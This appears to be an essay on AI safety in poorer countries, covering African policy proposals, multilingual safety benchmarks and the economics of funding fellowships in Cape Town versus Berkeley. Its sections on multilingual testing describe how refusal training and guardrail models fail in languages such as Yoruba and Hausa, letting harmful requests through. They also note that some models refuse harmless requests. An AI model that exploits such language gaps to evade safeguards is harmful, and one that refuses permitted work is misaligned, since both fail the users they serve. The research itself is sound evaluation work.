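Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 per cent) had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers counted a country if they found evidence of a government framework, government action or work by organisations outside government.

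This was an easy test to pass. Kenya was the only country with evidence of all three, and part of that evidence was a plan that called for a future AI strategy. But data collection ended in November 2023, so it missed later work such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework. The figure is therefore a rough count of countries that had made a start by late 2023.

The white paper makes five proposals:

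1. Base AI policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the people most exposed to harm.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test local models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced ones.
3. Teach the public, from schoolchildren to policymakers, to understand AI and recognise misinformation made with it.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
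5. Hold a yearly African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, to share standards and bargain jointly with technology companies.

Kenya has since gone some way towards the second proposal at a national level. Its AI Safety Institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, though public records show no dedicated computing power, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

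The early-warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio, so a government could also use it to find its critics. Segun and colleagues themselves warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition. An independent body would be a safer operator than a ministry, and could publish how many known fakes the system catches in each language.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also defines harm broadly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares it with the European Union's AI Act, which ranks risks by seriousness, from minimal to unacceptable. The African strategy groups risks by type: environmental damage, faults such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The structural problems include unequal access to AI, so the strategy counts having too little AI as a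 harm.

### New Delhi and Washington

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its five founding partners include a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, another founding partner, announced five projects for the first year:

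- tests of how well AI models work in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents;
- work on how governments buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs;
- an evaluation of whether AI health tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

None of these is about biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. The work on government buying may have the most direct effect on companies. Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant said at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. A health ministry could impose one by refusing to buy any chatbot that fails a test in the country's main languages.

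Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are not neutral, because the few institutions that write them decide which harms to measure. He wanted AI safety to cover environmental damage and misinformation. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several similar networks were starting at the same time and asked them to coordinate. If each wrote its own Swahili benchmark, nobody could compare the results.

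A year earlier, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, announced commentaries on AI safety in Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, Latin America and the Caribbean. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) argues that AI safety research rests on Western assumptions and has paid too much attention to speculative existential risks and too little to present harms. She wants affected communities to help set standards and governments to measure whether participation is growing.

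The six contributors chose very different subjects. Ben Kereopa-Yorke wrote about an Indigenous approach to safety in Oceania based on environmental justice and control over data, while Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wrote about how Southeast Asia could build its own language tests and train more specialists.

Okolo also recommends adding local exams, such as the West African school-leaving exam or Thailand's medical licensing exam, to the standard tests of AI models. These exams would show whether a model can correctly answer questions that matter locally. They would be weaker tests of safety, since a model could pass a medical exam and still give a patient dangerous advice.

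### The catastrophic-risk agenda

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) starts from a different harm, human extinction, and treats ordinary AI safety as a separate subject that may or may not help prevent it. It argues that fixes to present systems are useful for human survival if they also work on much more powerful ones, but could give people a false sense of security if they stop working as AI improves. *ARCHES* also states that the AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk, which is not a safe assumption about current systems.

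| Agenda | Main harms | Who suffers them | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | Disinformation, surveillance, bias, job losses, pollution, misuse by armed groups | People in African countries, especially the most vulnerable | Legal protection, an African institute, warnings in local languages |
| Global South Network | Unreliable or unfair systems in health, work and public services | People in poorer countries, with particular attention to women | Local tests that change what companies build and governments buy |
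| Okolo | Exclusion, bias, systems that ignore local culture | Communities in poorer countries and marginalised groups in rich ones | Affected people help to set the standards |
| *ARCHES* | Human extinction | Everyone | Safety methods that still work on far more capable systems |

The agendas have more in common than the harms they focus on suggest. Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they want an African institute to test the most advanced models. They worry about terrorists using AI, as do people who fear engineered pandemics. They also point out that scarce resources could make AI's harms more severe in Africa. For example, an epidemic caused by someone misusing AI would probably kill more people where there are few hospitals.

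Some people work on both sides. Cecil Abungu, who founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, is one of Segun's co-authors and the first author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which the white paper cites. Grace Chege, a junior scholar at ILINA, wrote the Brookings series' contribution on Africa, about how openly available models affect technical safety work there. ILINA has invited fellows to study how to prevent biological attacks, and AI Safety South Africa has worked on evaluations for the British government's institute.

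A funder who assumes that Kenyan applicants want to study bias could therefore overlook people who share its worries about catastrophe. It could also overestimate how much agreement there is in its own country. Okolo was in Washington when she made her criticism, and she counts Black, Indigenous and disabled people in rich countries among the people AI harms most.

### Why a model can be less safe in another language

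A chatbot first learns from a large collection of text, much of it in English. Its developers then teach it which kinds of request to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable answers, also mostly in English. If it has seen very little Yoruba, it may fail to connect a dangerous request in Yoruba with the English examples, and so answer it.

Many products also have a guardrail model, a separate program that checks requests or answers for danger. It can have the same weakness if it was trained mostly in English. Developers may not notice either problem if they also test mainly in English.

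Later corrections to a model can also fail to carry over from one language to another. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers corrected facts inside a model in English. The corrections often had no effect in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada, so speakers of those languages could still get the old, wrong answer. But the remedy need not be expensive. In another experiment, researchers adjusted about 3 per cent of a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) to suit each language. Safety improved in all ten languages tested, and the model kept its general abilities.

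### What recent tests found

The test that Singapore led with Kenya and other countries found moderate gaps. On average, human reviewers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Vij and colleagues found that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, depending on the type of harm, so a Kenyan clinic's choice of model could matter a great deal.

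The models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On requests for private information, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The institutes ran most of these tests only once, in early 2025, on models that are now old.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each situation they prepared both harmful and harmless requests, which also catches models that refuse too much. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers out of 100. These are the scores for six of the ten models:

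| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
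| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The first two are commercial models that people use over the internet. Anyone can download the other four, and the last three are small enough to run on a good laptop. The top score may be slightly too high, because the grader belongs to the same family of models as GPT-5.6 Luna, though the team also had people check a sample of the grades.

Some answers in African languages were too garbled to help anybody, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". Simply counting unhelpful answers would have misclassified them as refusals. A model that is harmless only because its Wolof is bad can't answer harmless questions usefully either. It may become more dangerous as its Wolof improves, unless its developers also make it better at refusing harmful requests.

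*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a much smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the last row. Given 75 harmful requests in each language, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375, or 9.3 per cent. If the true rate in English were also 9.3 per cent, the chance of getting 75 safe answers would be less than one in a thousand (0.907^75).

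A small guardrail model from the Llama Guard family classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues found that models in this family often miss harm in African languages, so the true number of unsafe answers in Swahili and Yoruba may be higher than reported.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. Some models refused harmless requests, while others let unsafe answers through. Agreement is much harder to reach across 12 languages than across two, so the 12.8 per cent makes the typical difference between two languages look larger than it is. If agreement means that all 12 match, and each language independently gives the usual verdict 84 per cent of the time, all 12 would give it for only about 12 per cent of prompts.

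On present evidence, the safety gap in African languages is mainly a problem for ordinary users and only secondarily a route to catastrophe. Someone who fears that AI will help a terrorist make a weapon should care most about the strongest models, and the average gap is small in the best model that Azime and colleagues graded. That is only partly reassuring, since one detailed answer to the wrong person could be enough. A clinic or school with little money is more likely to use a small free model, where the gap can exceed 40 points.

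### "I have thrown away water"

At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, her home country. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs to go to a health facility. But if she describes this to an advice service, the local expression translates literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and a model that reads it that way could miss the emergency.

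Sibande offered this as an illustration and did not report an actual case. The better current models may already interpret the phrase correctly, but someone has to test this.

Standard safety tests would probably miss this failure. The woman has asked for nothing harmful, so the model has nothing to refuse, and its reply might be polite and medically correct advice about spilled water. To find the problem, a tester would need to know how women in Malawi describe labour and which symptoms require a referral. A Malawian midwife could probably list dozens of phrases women use in an afternoon. A developer could then give the model those phrases and measure how often it tells the woman to go to a clinic.

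### Whether local researchers were needed

Well-funded teams elsewhere, or anyone with a laptop, can find the basic gap between languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work at Oracle America, and Singapore's institute ran the joint test in all ten languages. The test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used machine translation and took about two hours on one computer. A grant for a researcher in Lagos to translate a standard set of English requests into Yoruba and count the refusals would therefore add fairly little.

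*AfriGuard* is a mixed case. Its two lead authors are at Saarland University in Germany and belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Other authors are at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa. The Lacuna Fund and Google's charitable arm funded the work. An American AI model, Grok 3, wrote the situations and requests in English. Native speakers then checked whether the situations were realistic, labelled the requests and corrected the translations. The team took some of its categories of harm from African work on AI policy, including Segun's. The tested models often did worst on systemic and ethical risk, two categories that African policy papers had already raised as concerns.

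Knowing a language is sometimes not enough to judge whether an answer is safe. When Canadian staff checked the Cantonese answers in the joint test, they judged them by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been free to copy in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped with the request would have broken no Canadian law. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar problem with culture. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local reviewers found insulting or harmful.

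Local researchers can also add harms that others did not think to test. In a later joint exercise, on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three African projects on safety in several languages, and only this one introduced risks defined from African experience. But the public records do not show Kenya running any models, and the lead countries' methods determined the scores. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, was not a member of the group.

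The same paper describes a Spanish-led study of fetal scans from five African countries. The study needed only one ordinary graphics processor. African clinicians collected the images, but none of them designed the study or analysed the results, and more computing power would not have given them those roles. For work like this, a funder could instead pay an African researcher to choose the question and lead the analysis, and let a partner abroad run the models if that is cheaper.

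### Whether a wider definition dilutes the work

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give three reasons against equating AI safety with existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and lead the public to think the field deals only with the end of the world. People who doubt predictions of catastrophe may also resist useful safety measures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, where people learned to prevent accidents by testing and monitoring.

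Their review shows that plenty of such work exists, but their search was bound to find a lot. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is common in ordinary engineering. They then removed papers that gave no clear safety motive, which cut 2,783 candidates to 383. The review is good evidence that the work is varied, but weaker evidence of how many researchers think of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also say that existential risks remain important.

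People with the narrow concern can object that a wide definition dilutes effort. If electronic waste, unemployment and human extinction all count as AI safety, a donor can fund work on the easiest one and report that it has supported the field. Environmental charities and labour ministries already have reasons to work on the first two, while few organisations would replace a lost grant for research on uncontrollable AI. Even Banifatemi, who supports the Global South Network, said that the idea of safety had become so diffuse that it was unclear what to evaluate.

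The best reply is that defining a field broadly doesn't determine how its money is divided. Medicine includes both acne and Ebola, and a government can still reserve money for epidemics. A broader definition may also bring in people and money the field would not otherwise get, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect, but nobody has measured whether it does.

A wider definition of AI safety could help or hurt catastrophic-risk research, depending on how much of the new work is relevant to it. Suppose the wider definition draws 20 researchers away from catastrophic risks but attracts 300 others to AI safety. If one in ten of the newcomers does work that also helps to prevent catastrophe, catastrophic-risk research gains ten people overall. If only one in 20 does, it loses five. Research on why safety training fails to carry over from English to Hausa has a fair chance of also helping to prevent catastrophe,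 because a safeguard that fails in a new language may fail in other unfamiliar situations. Research on computer waste in Accra is very unlikely to help prevent catastrophe, although it may do more for the people who live near the dump.

Funders could avoid much of the argument over definitions by naming the harms they will pay to reduce instead of calling for "AI safety" proposals. A researcher in Accra would then quickly know whether to apply.

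## Whether the same money would do more elsewhere

A three-month research fellowship in Cape Town costs about half as much per person as one in Berkeley, so it needs to achieve only about half as much to be equally good value. But much of the saving may come from giving fellows less computing power, and senior researchers' time is just as scarce wherever the fellow lives. Policy work could be better value than either fellowship, though nobody can estimate its chances of success well enough to be sure.

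### The break-even

A donor can compare grants with a simple formula:

value per dollar = chance of useful work × value of that work × additionality ÷ cost

Additionality is the share of the result that would not have happened without the grant. Multiplying the first three terms gives the grant's expected value. A local grant that costs half as much as a hub grant is the better buy if its expected value is more than half as large.

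MATS, the mentoring programme in Berkeley and London, has published a cost for the comparison. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500, which gives the first row of this table:

| Hub fellowship | Cost per person | Share of its expected value that the Cape Town grant must reach |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, one additional fellow | $40,800 | 50% |
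| MATS, rough average cost | $60,000 | 34% |
| Anthropic, stipend and computing only | $127,000 | 16% |

The second row includes costs that don't rise with each extra fellow, such as much of the spending on staff. In 2024 MATS spent about $35,000 per fellow, even without counting staff time, while an additional fellow cost $22,400 to $24,400, according to Manifund's *MATS Funding*. If the average is still about 1.5 times the cost of one more place, it is now around $60,000. The Cape Town figure includes research managers and overheads, so the average is the fairer comparison for a donor choosing between whole programmes. The $40,800 figure is more relevant to a donor who could pay for one more place at MATS.

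Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives the length as four months, which brings the total to about $127,000 per fellow, before the cost of mentors or desks. OpenAI's fellowship pays the same rates, according to crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship*.

Some hub fellowships are less expensive. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $14,000 to $17,000. The same three items in Cape Town cost about $11,900 for a programme a month longer. London is still more expensive than Cape Town, but by much less than Berkeley is.

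Some local programmes are far cheaper than the one in Cape Town. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* proposes a five-week discussion course for $5,527, followed by three months of mentoring for three to five projects for $5,500. Each project would cost between $1,100 and $1,800, less than a twentieth of the cost of a place at MATS. But the participants would probably work in their spare time, so the chance of useful research is also much lower.

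### Costs that are not lower in Cape Town

Processors cost the same to rent from Cape Town as from Berkeley. In autumn 2026 MATS gave its fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks the computing comes to about $18,400, nearly the entire cost of a place in Cape Town, where the computing budget was $410.

If Kidd's $40,800 includes a computing budget of that size, removing computing from both programmes leaves $22,400 for MATS and $20,100 for Cape Town. The local grant would then need 90 per cent of the hub grant's expected value to match it per dollar. A hub could also run legal research, or tests that need a few hundred dollars of computing, without the computing budget, so funding those projects locally saves much less than it first appears.

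Travel can cost more for researchers who live far away, since they may need to fly to conferences and to meet mentors. Mentors' time is also valuable, even when they volunteer it. MATS fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

To see how much these inputs matter, suppose a useful piece of work is worth 100 points wherever someone does it. A hub fellow has a 40 per cent chance of producing one, and additionality is 40 per cent. A local fellow has less help and only a 20 per cent chance, but additionality is 50 per cent because few other donors are nearby. The hub grant is then worth 16 points and the local grant 10. These numbers are invented, but the table shows what happens when one of them changes:

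| Assumption | Local points per $100,000 | Hub points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, $20,500 against $40,800 | 49 | 39 |
| Local fellow needs $5,000 more for travel | 39 | 39 |
| Local fellow needs $18,400 of computing | 26 | 39 |
| Each fellow uses mentors' time worth $7,500 | 36 | 33 |
| Local work is worth half as much | 24 | 39 |
| Additionality of the local grant is 25% | 24 | 39 |
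| Additionality of the hub grant is 20% | 49 | 20 |

In the starting case, the local grant is 25 per cent better value, but two extra intercontinental trips could cancel that advantage. Halving the additionality of either grant has a much larger effect. A funder would therefore gain more by finding out what its applicants would do without the money than by negotiating a cheaper office.

Averages can also mislead. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning the best people produce far more than the rest. Suppose one fellow in 20 does work worth 100 points and the others produce one point each. A programme that misses the best person loses 84 per cent of the total. Cape Town had over 1,000 applicants for ten places, so choosing well may have mattered more than any saving on rent.

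### What another dollar adds in a hub

MATS has a good record. Kidd reports that 80 per cent of its fellows from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations or teams. But like the programmes in poorer countries, it has not published results for similar people who did not take part, and some of its fellows would surely have found safety jobs anyway.

A new donor to MATS must also ask whether someone else would have paid. Kidd describes the programme as well funded by Coefficient Giving, though MATS wanted more money to expand. In September, the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* said that effective altruism had plenty of institutional money and that billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered. It also advertised Coefficient Giving's offer to founders of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A small donor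 adds little to a project that can apply for sums like those.

Many people in or near hubs still lack support. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* puts the acceptance rate of one mentored fellowship at around 3.5 per cent, so about 28 applicants are rejected for every one accepted. If the best rejected applicants are nearly as good as the fellows, a donor could pay some of them to do research where they already live. This would cost less for someone in Kampala than for someone in San Francisco, and the fellowship would already have done most of the assessment.

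Remote programmes make it easier to fund researchers in poorer countries. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time research from anywhere with an internet connection, along with computing and a research manager who works with each team daily. A fellow in Nairobi would receive the same stipend as one in California but pay less rent. Such a programme could take more people by adjusting stipends to local living costs, but it would then have to justify paying one fellow half as much as another on the same team.

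### Paying people to move

Bringing a researcher from Nairobi to Berkeley for a fellowship costs about the same as supporting one who already lives nearby, because MATS provides housing, meals and travel. The extra cost comes later, if the researcher stays and needs a San Francisco salary. The gain Moretti measured in larger clusters is too small to cover that extra cost, except perhaps for beginners with no mentor at home.

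MATS arranges American J-1 exchange visas for foreign fellows, but the United States has suspended most of these for citizens of Nigeria and several other countries. MATS says it can probably place people with visa trouble in its London office, although it offers no visa support there. It allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. Paying people to move therefore works better for Kenyans or Brazilians than for Nigerians.

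A short visit to a hub followed by a longer period at home may be the best use of a travel budget, because the researcher could make contacts in the hub and then use them while living somewhere cheaper. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months and spend it in Berkeley, in London or working remotely. At the Cape Town stipend of $3,000 a month, six months at home would cost $18,000, bringing the total, including ten weeks in the hub, to about $59,000.

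### Policy work with governments

Policy work differs from a fellowship because most attempts achieve nothing, but one success could affect every AI company. Suppose a good law is worth as much as 10,000 useful research projects. A donor with $1 million could fund about 49 places like those in Cape Town, which would produce about five extra projects on the assumptions above. Giving the money to a campaign for the law would be better if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than about one in 2,000. Nobody can tell in advance whether a campaign will raise that chance by one in 1,000 or one in 4,000, so a donor can't use this calculation to choose between them.

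The case for spending in Washington is unusually strong now. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* argues that the Congress elected in November may serve during the two most important years for AI. Wiblin expects a strong standalone law to be difficult to pass, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats have about 56 and 250. But he thinks narrower measures could win large majorities in both parties. One would require AI companies to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and others might protect whistleblowers or make companies report incidents.

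But more money may not help much. In July, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that newly rich AI employees would find only a handful of safety advocacy groups in Washington, most using similar tactics. Giving the money to those few groups could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, which would take time to build.

The two uses of money do not always compete. Astral Codex Ten points out that some candidates and partisan organisations cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. A private foundation in the United States cannot pay for a candidate's campaign but can support a researcher in Nairobi. Policy work may therefore be the better choice for one donor but unavailable to another.

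### If there are only a year or two left

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, moved its forecasts of AI progress much earlier, mainly because of an outside estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

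If AI can soon do the research itself, a student who starts a course in Kampala this winter may still be learning when that happens. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez tells listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast that next year could be the last in which they can make a difference. She concludes that people should switch to AI safety immediately, but someone who needs three years of training cannot do that.

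Human research might stop mattering before a beginner's work is ready. This is a serious objection to funding beginners, but it applies to beginners in Berkeley too. If there is an even chance of this happening, the expected value of both the local grant and the hub grant falls by half, and the break-even between them doesn't change. The comparison with experienced people does change, because they could finish something useful in six months. If time is short, a computer security lecturer in Kampala is a better bet than a new graduate in California. Small grants also suit short forecasts, since BlueDot Impact can decide in five days.

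The forecasts have moved a good deal. In January, tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian news report, reported that the same group had just pushed its date for superintelligence back to about 2034. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its date for AI replacing a company's programmers more than a year earlier. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a donor who opened or closed a training programme at each update would have wasted a lot of money.

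Another forecaster, Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when events take longer. A funder could therefore spend most of its money on people who can contribute now and keep some for people who will be ready in 2029. Progress could also slow as a matter of policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the heads of four leading AI companies agreed in September to "pace the frontier", and if they do, newcomers will have longer to learn.

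### Work far from the laboratories

Some safety work is only possible inside AI companies. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and published the results in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Putting a safety method into a commercial product means making the model less dangerous without making it worse at everything else, and outsiders cannot study this. The companies mostly give the work to their own engineers. A grant in Nairobi will not produce anyone who does this work, and most grants in San Francisco will not either.

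Much of the other research needs no special access. Even Anthropic's fellows, who work in Berkeley or London with mentors from the company, mainly use freely available models and services that anyone can buy. Their advantage is the mentor, who knows what the company has already tried and can show the result to the right colleague. AI Safety South Africa partly made up for the lack of such a mentor by doing paid work for the British government's institute, which had a reason to read the results because it had asked for the tests.

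A distant researcher without such a customer may write a good paper that nobody at a laboratory reads. In the formula, this lowers the value of the work but not the chance of completing it. Before paying for the research, a funder can cheaply reduce the risk by finding one person at a company or government institute who wants the answer.

### Too few mentors

The people MATS interviewed described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. A group may have the money to hire five juniors but nobody with time to teach them, so it waits for someone who needs no teaching. Groups also rely heavily on references from people they trust, and one complained that every professor says their students are brilliant. A strong letter from an unknown supervisor in Cape Town would therefore count for less than a moderate one from a known researcher in Berkeley.

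If mentors are the main constraint, funding researchers in a cheaper place saves money but doesn't get more out of each hour of mentoring. Suppose each mentor gives one hour a week, for ten weeks at MATS and 13 in Cape Town. On the starting assumptions, the hub grant produces 1.6 points per hour of mentoring and the local grant about 0.8. A mentor at Google DeepMind with time for two students should then take the two best applicants, wherever they live, because the saving on rent hardly matters.

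But the supply of mentors can grow. MATS had 15 mentors in a cohort early in 2024 and received 78 applications to mentor the following winter. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 projects this spring, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. Apparently, many senior people can supervise a student remotely if someone else handles the administration.

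Local grants are most useful when they bring in supervisors the hubs would never have used. A professor of computer security in Kampala may need a few months to learn the safety literature, but she can then teach students every year. Unlike a grant to a student who relies on a weekly call to California, a grant for her time later saves mentors abroad many more hours than it uses at first.

AI is also changing who needs mentors. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected to want fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They said juniors often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Training a hundred people to run standard experiments, whether in Lagos or London, could therefore leave them with a skill that few employers want.

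Some interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, although the candidates would finish less research. The Cape Town budget for ten fellows could pay about 68 people a $3,000 stipend for a month. If a trusted researcher gave each of them the same task and a written assessment, the best would have a reference that employers abroad could compare with others. The assessors would need to be paid too, but for a first grant to unknown people, short trials look like a better use of scarce supervision than ten long fellowships.

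### When grantees leave

Ganguli's research suggests that grants can help scientists emigrate as well as stay. If a Kenyan researcher moves to London, a donor who wanted Kenya to have its own experts loses most of the investment, apart from any teaching or advice the researcher still provides.

Such losses can push the local grant below break-even. In the starting case it has 62.5 per cent of the hub grant's expected value and needs 50 per cent to break even. If three in ten grantees leave and the donor assigns no value to their grants, the figure falls to about 44 per cent. The donor should then ask whether it would still fund the grant at 44 per cent, or accept that some of its former grantees will live in London.

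In 2023 a Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp reported meeting several people from poorer countries who had been persuaded by the arguments for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships and ended up making AI more capable. That outcome is bad even for a donor who does not mind where researchers live. These were anecdotes, and the line between safety work and work that makes AI more capable is often unclear. But a programme that counts every job at an AI company as a success would count these people too.

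Requiring grantees to stay would discourage good applicants and be hard to enforce across borders. Offering them a second year's salary at home is fairer, because many leave for lack of a job. A donor that wants to build local expertise should budget for that year from the start, which brings the real cost of its programme to well over $20,500 a person.

### Influence on governments in poorer countries

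A researcher in Nairobi may have more influence through her own government than through her papers. Ministries decide which AI systems to buy, police forces decide which to use, and diplomats take positions in international talks. Few people advise these officials on AI safety, so they might read a careful submission properly. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa also have experience bringing richer and poorer countries together in negotiations.

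Local people have an advantage in this work. The MATS interviewees said candidates for policy jobs most often lack direct experience of government, including how officials make decisions and when they are open to advice. A Kenyan lawyer can learn these things about Kenya's ministries much more easily than a visitor, and needs no computing budget.

There is little evidence of results. One policy adviser spent part of 2025 helping to draft recommendations and statements for institutions in Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and elsewhere, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. This shows that an outsider can take part in several countries' consultations in a few months, but not that any government changed its policy. The programmes in Cape Town, Nairobi and Brazil do not seem to have published an example of their work changing a law or a diplomatic vote. They could look for one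 by comparing their submissions with the final texts and asking officials what they used.

The value of such influence also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule that Malawi's health ministry may buy only chatbots that pass a test in Chichewa would protect Malawian patients, whatever other countries did. A similar rule would have little effect on whether a company in California loses control of its most advanced model. To reduce that risk, smaller countries would probably have to act together or persuade the United States and China to reach an agreement.

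People who build the field in poorer countries have changed their minds about how fast to go. Before November 2022, the Brazilian organiser from Condor Camp thought that experiments in new countries carried little risk and produced useful information. After Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed and much of the funding was lost, he argued for slowing down. Professors in Brazil, India and Mexico were warning students that the subject resembled a doomsday cult. By the middle of 2023, ChatGPT had made AI risk a normal topic, and he favoured going ahead again, but with higher standards.

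He still thought it was usually a mistake for newcomers to approach policymakers. A minister who meets badly prepared advocates may turn to another interest group and stay with it, and a warning about powerful AI can convince a government that it needs to build powerful AI itself. He advised people to start with small courses and criticism from experienced colleagues. A funder that wants political influence soon should therefore look for former officials, lawyers and academics whom their governments already consult, and pay them to learn about AI safety.
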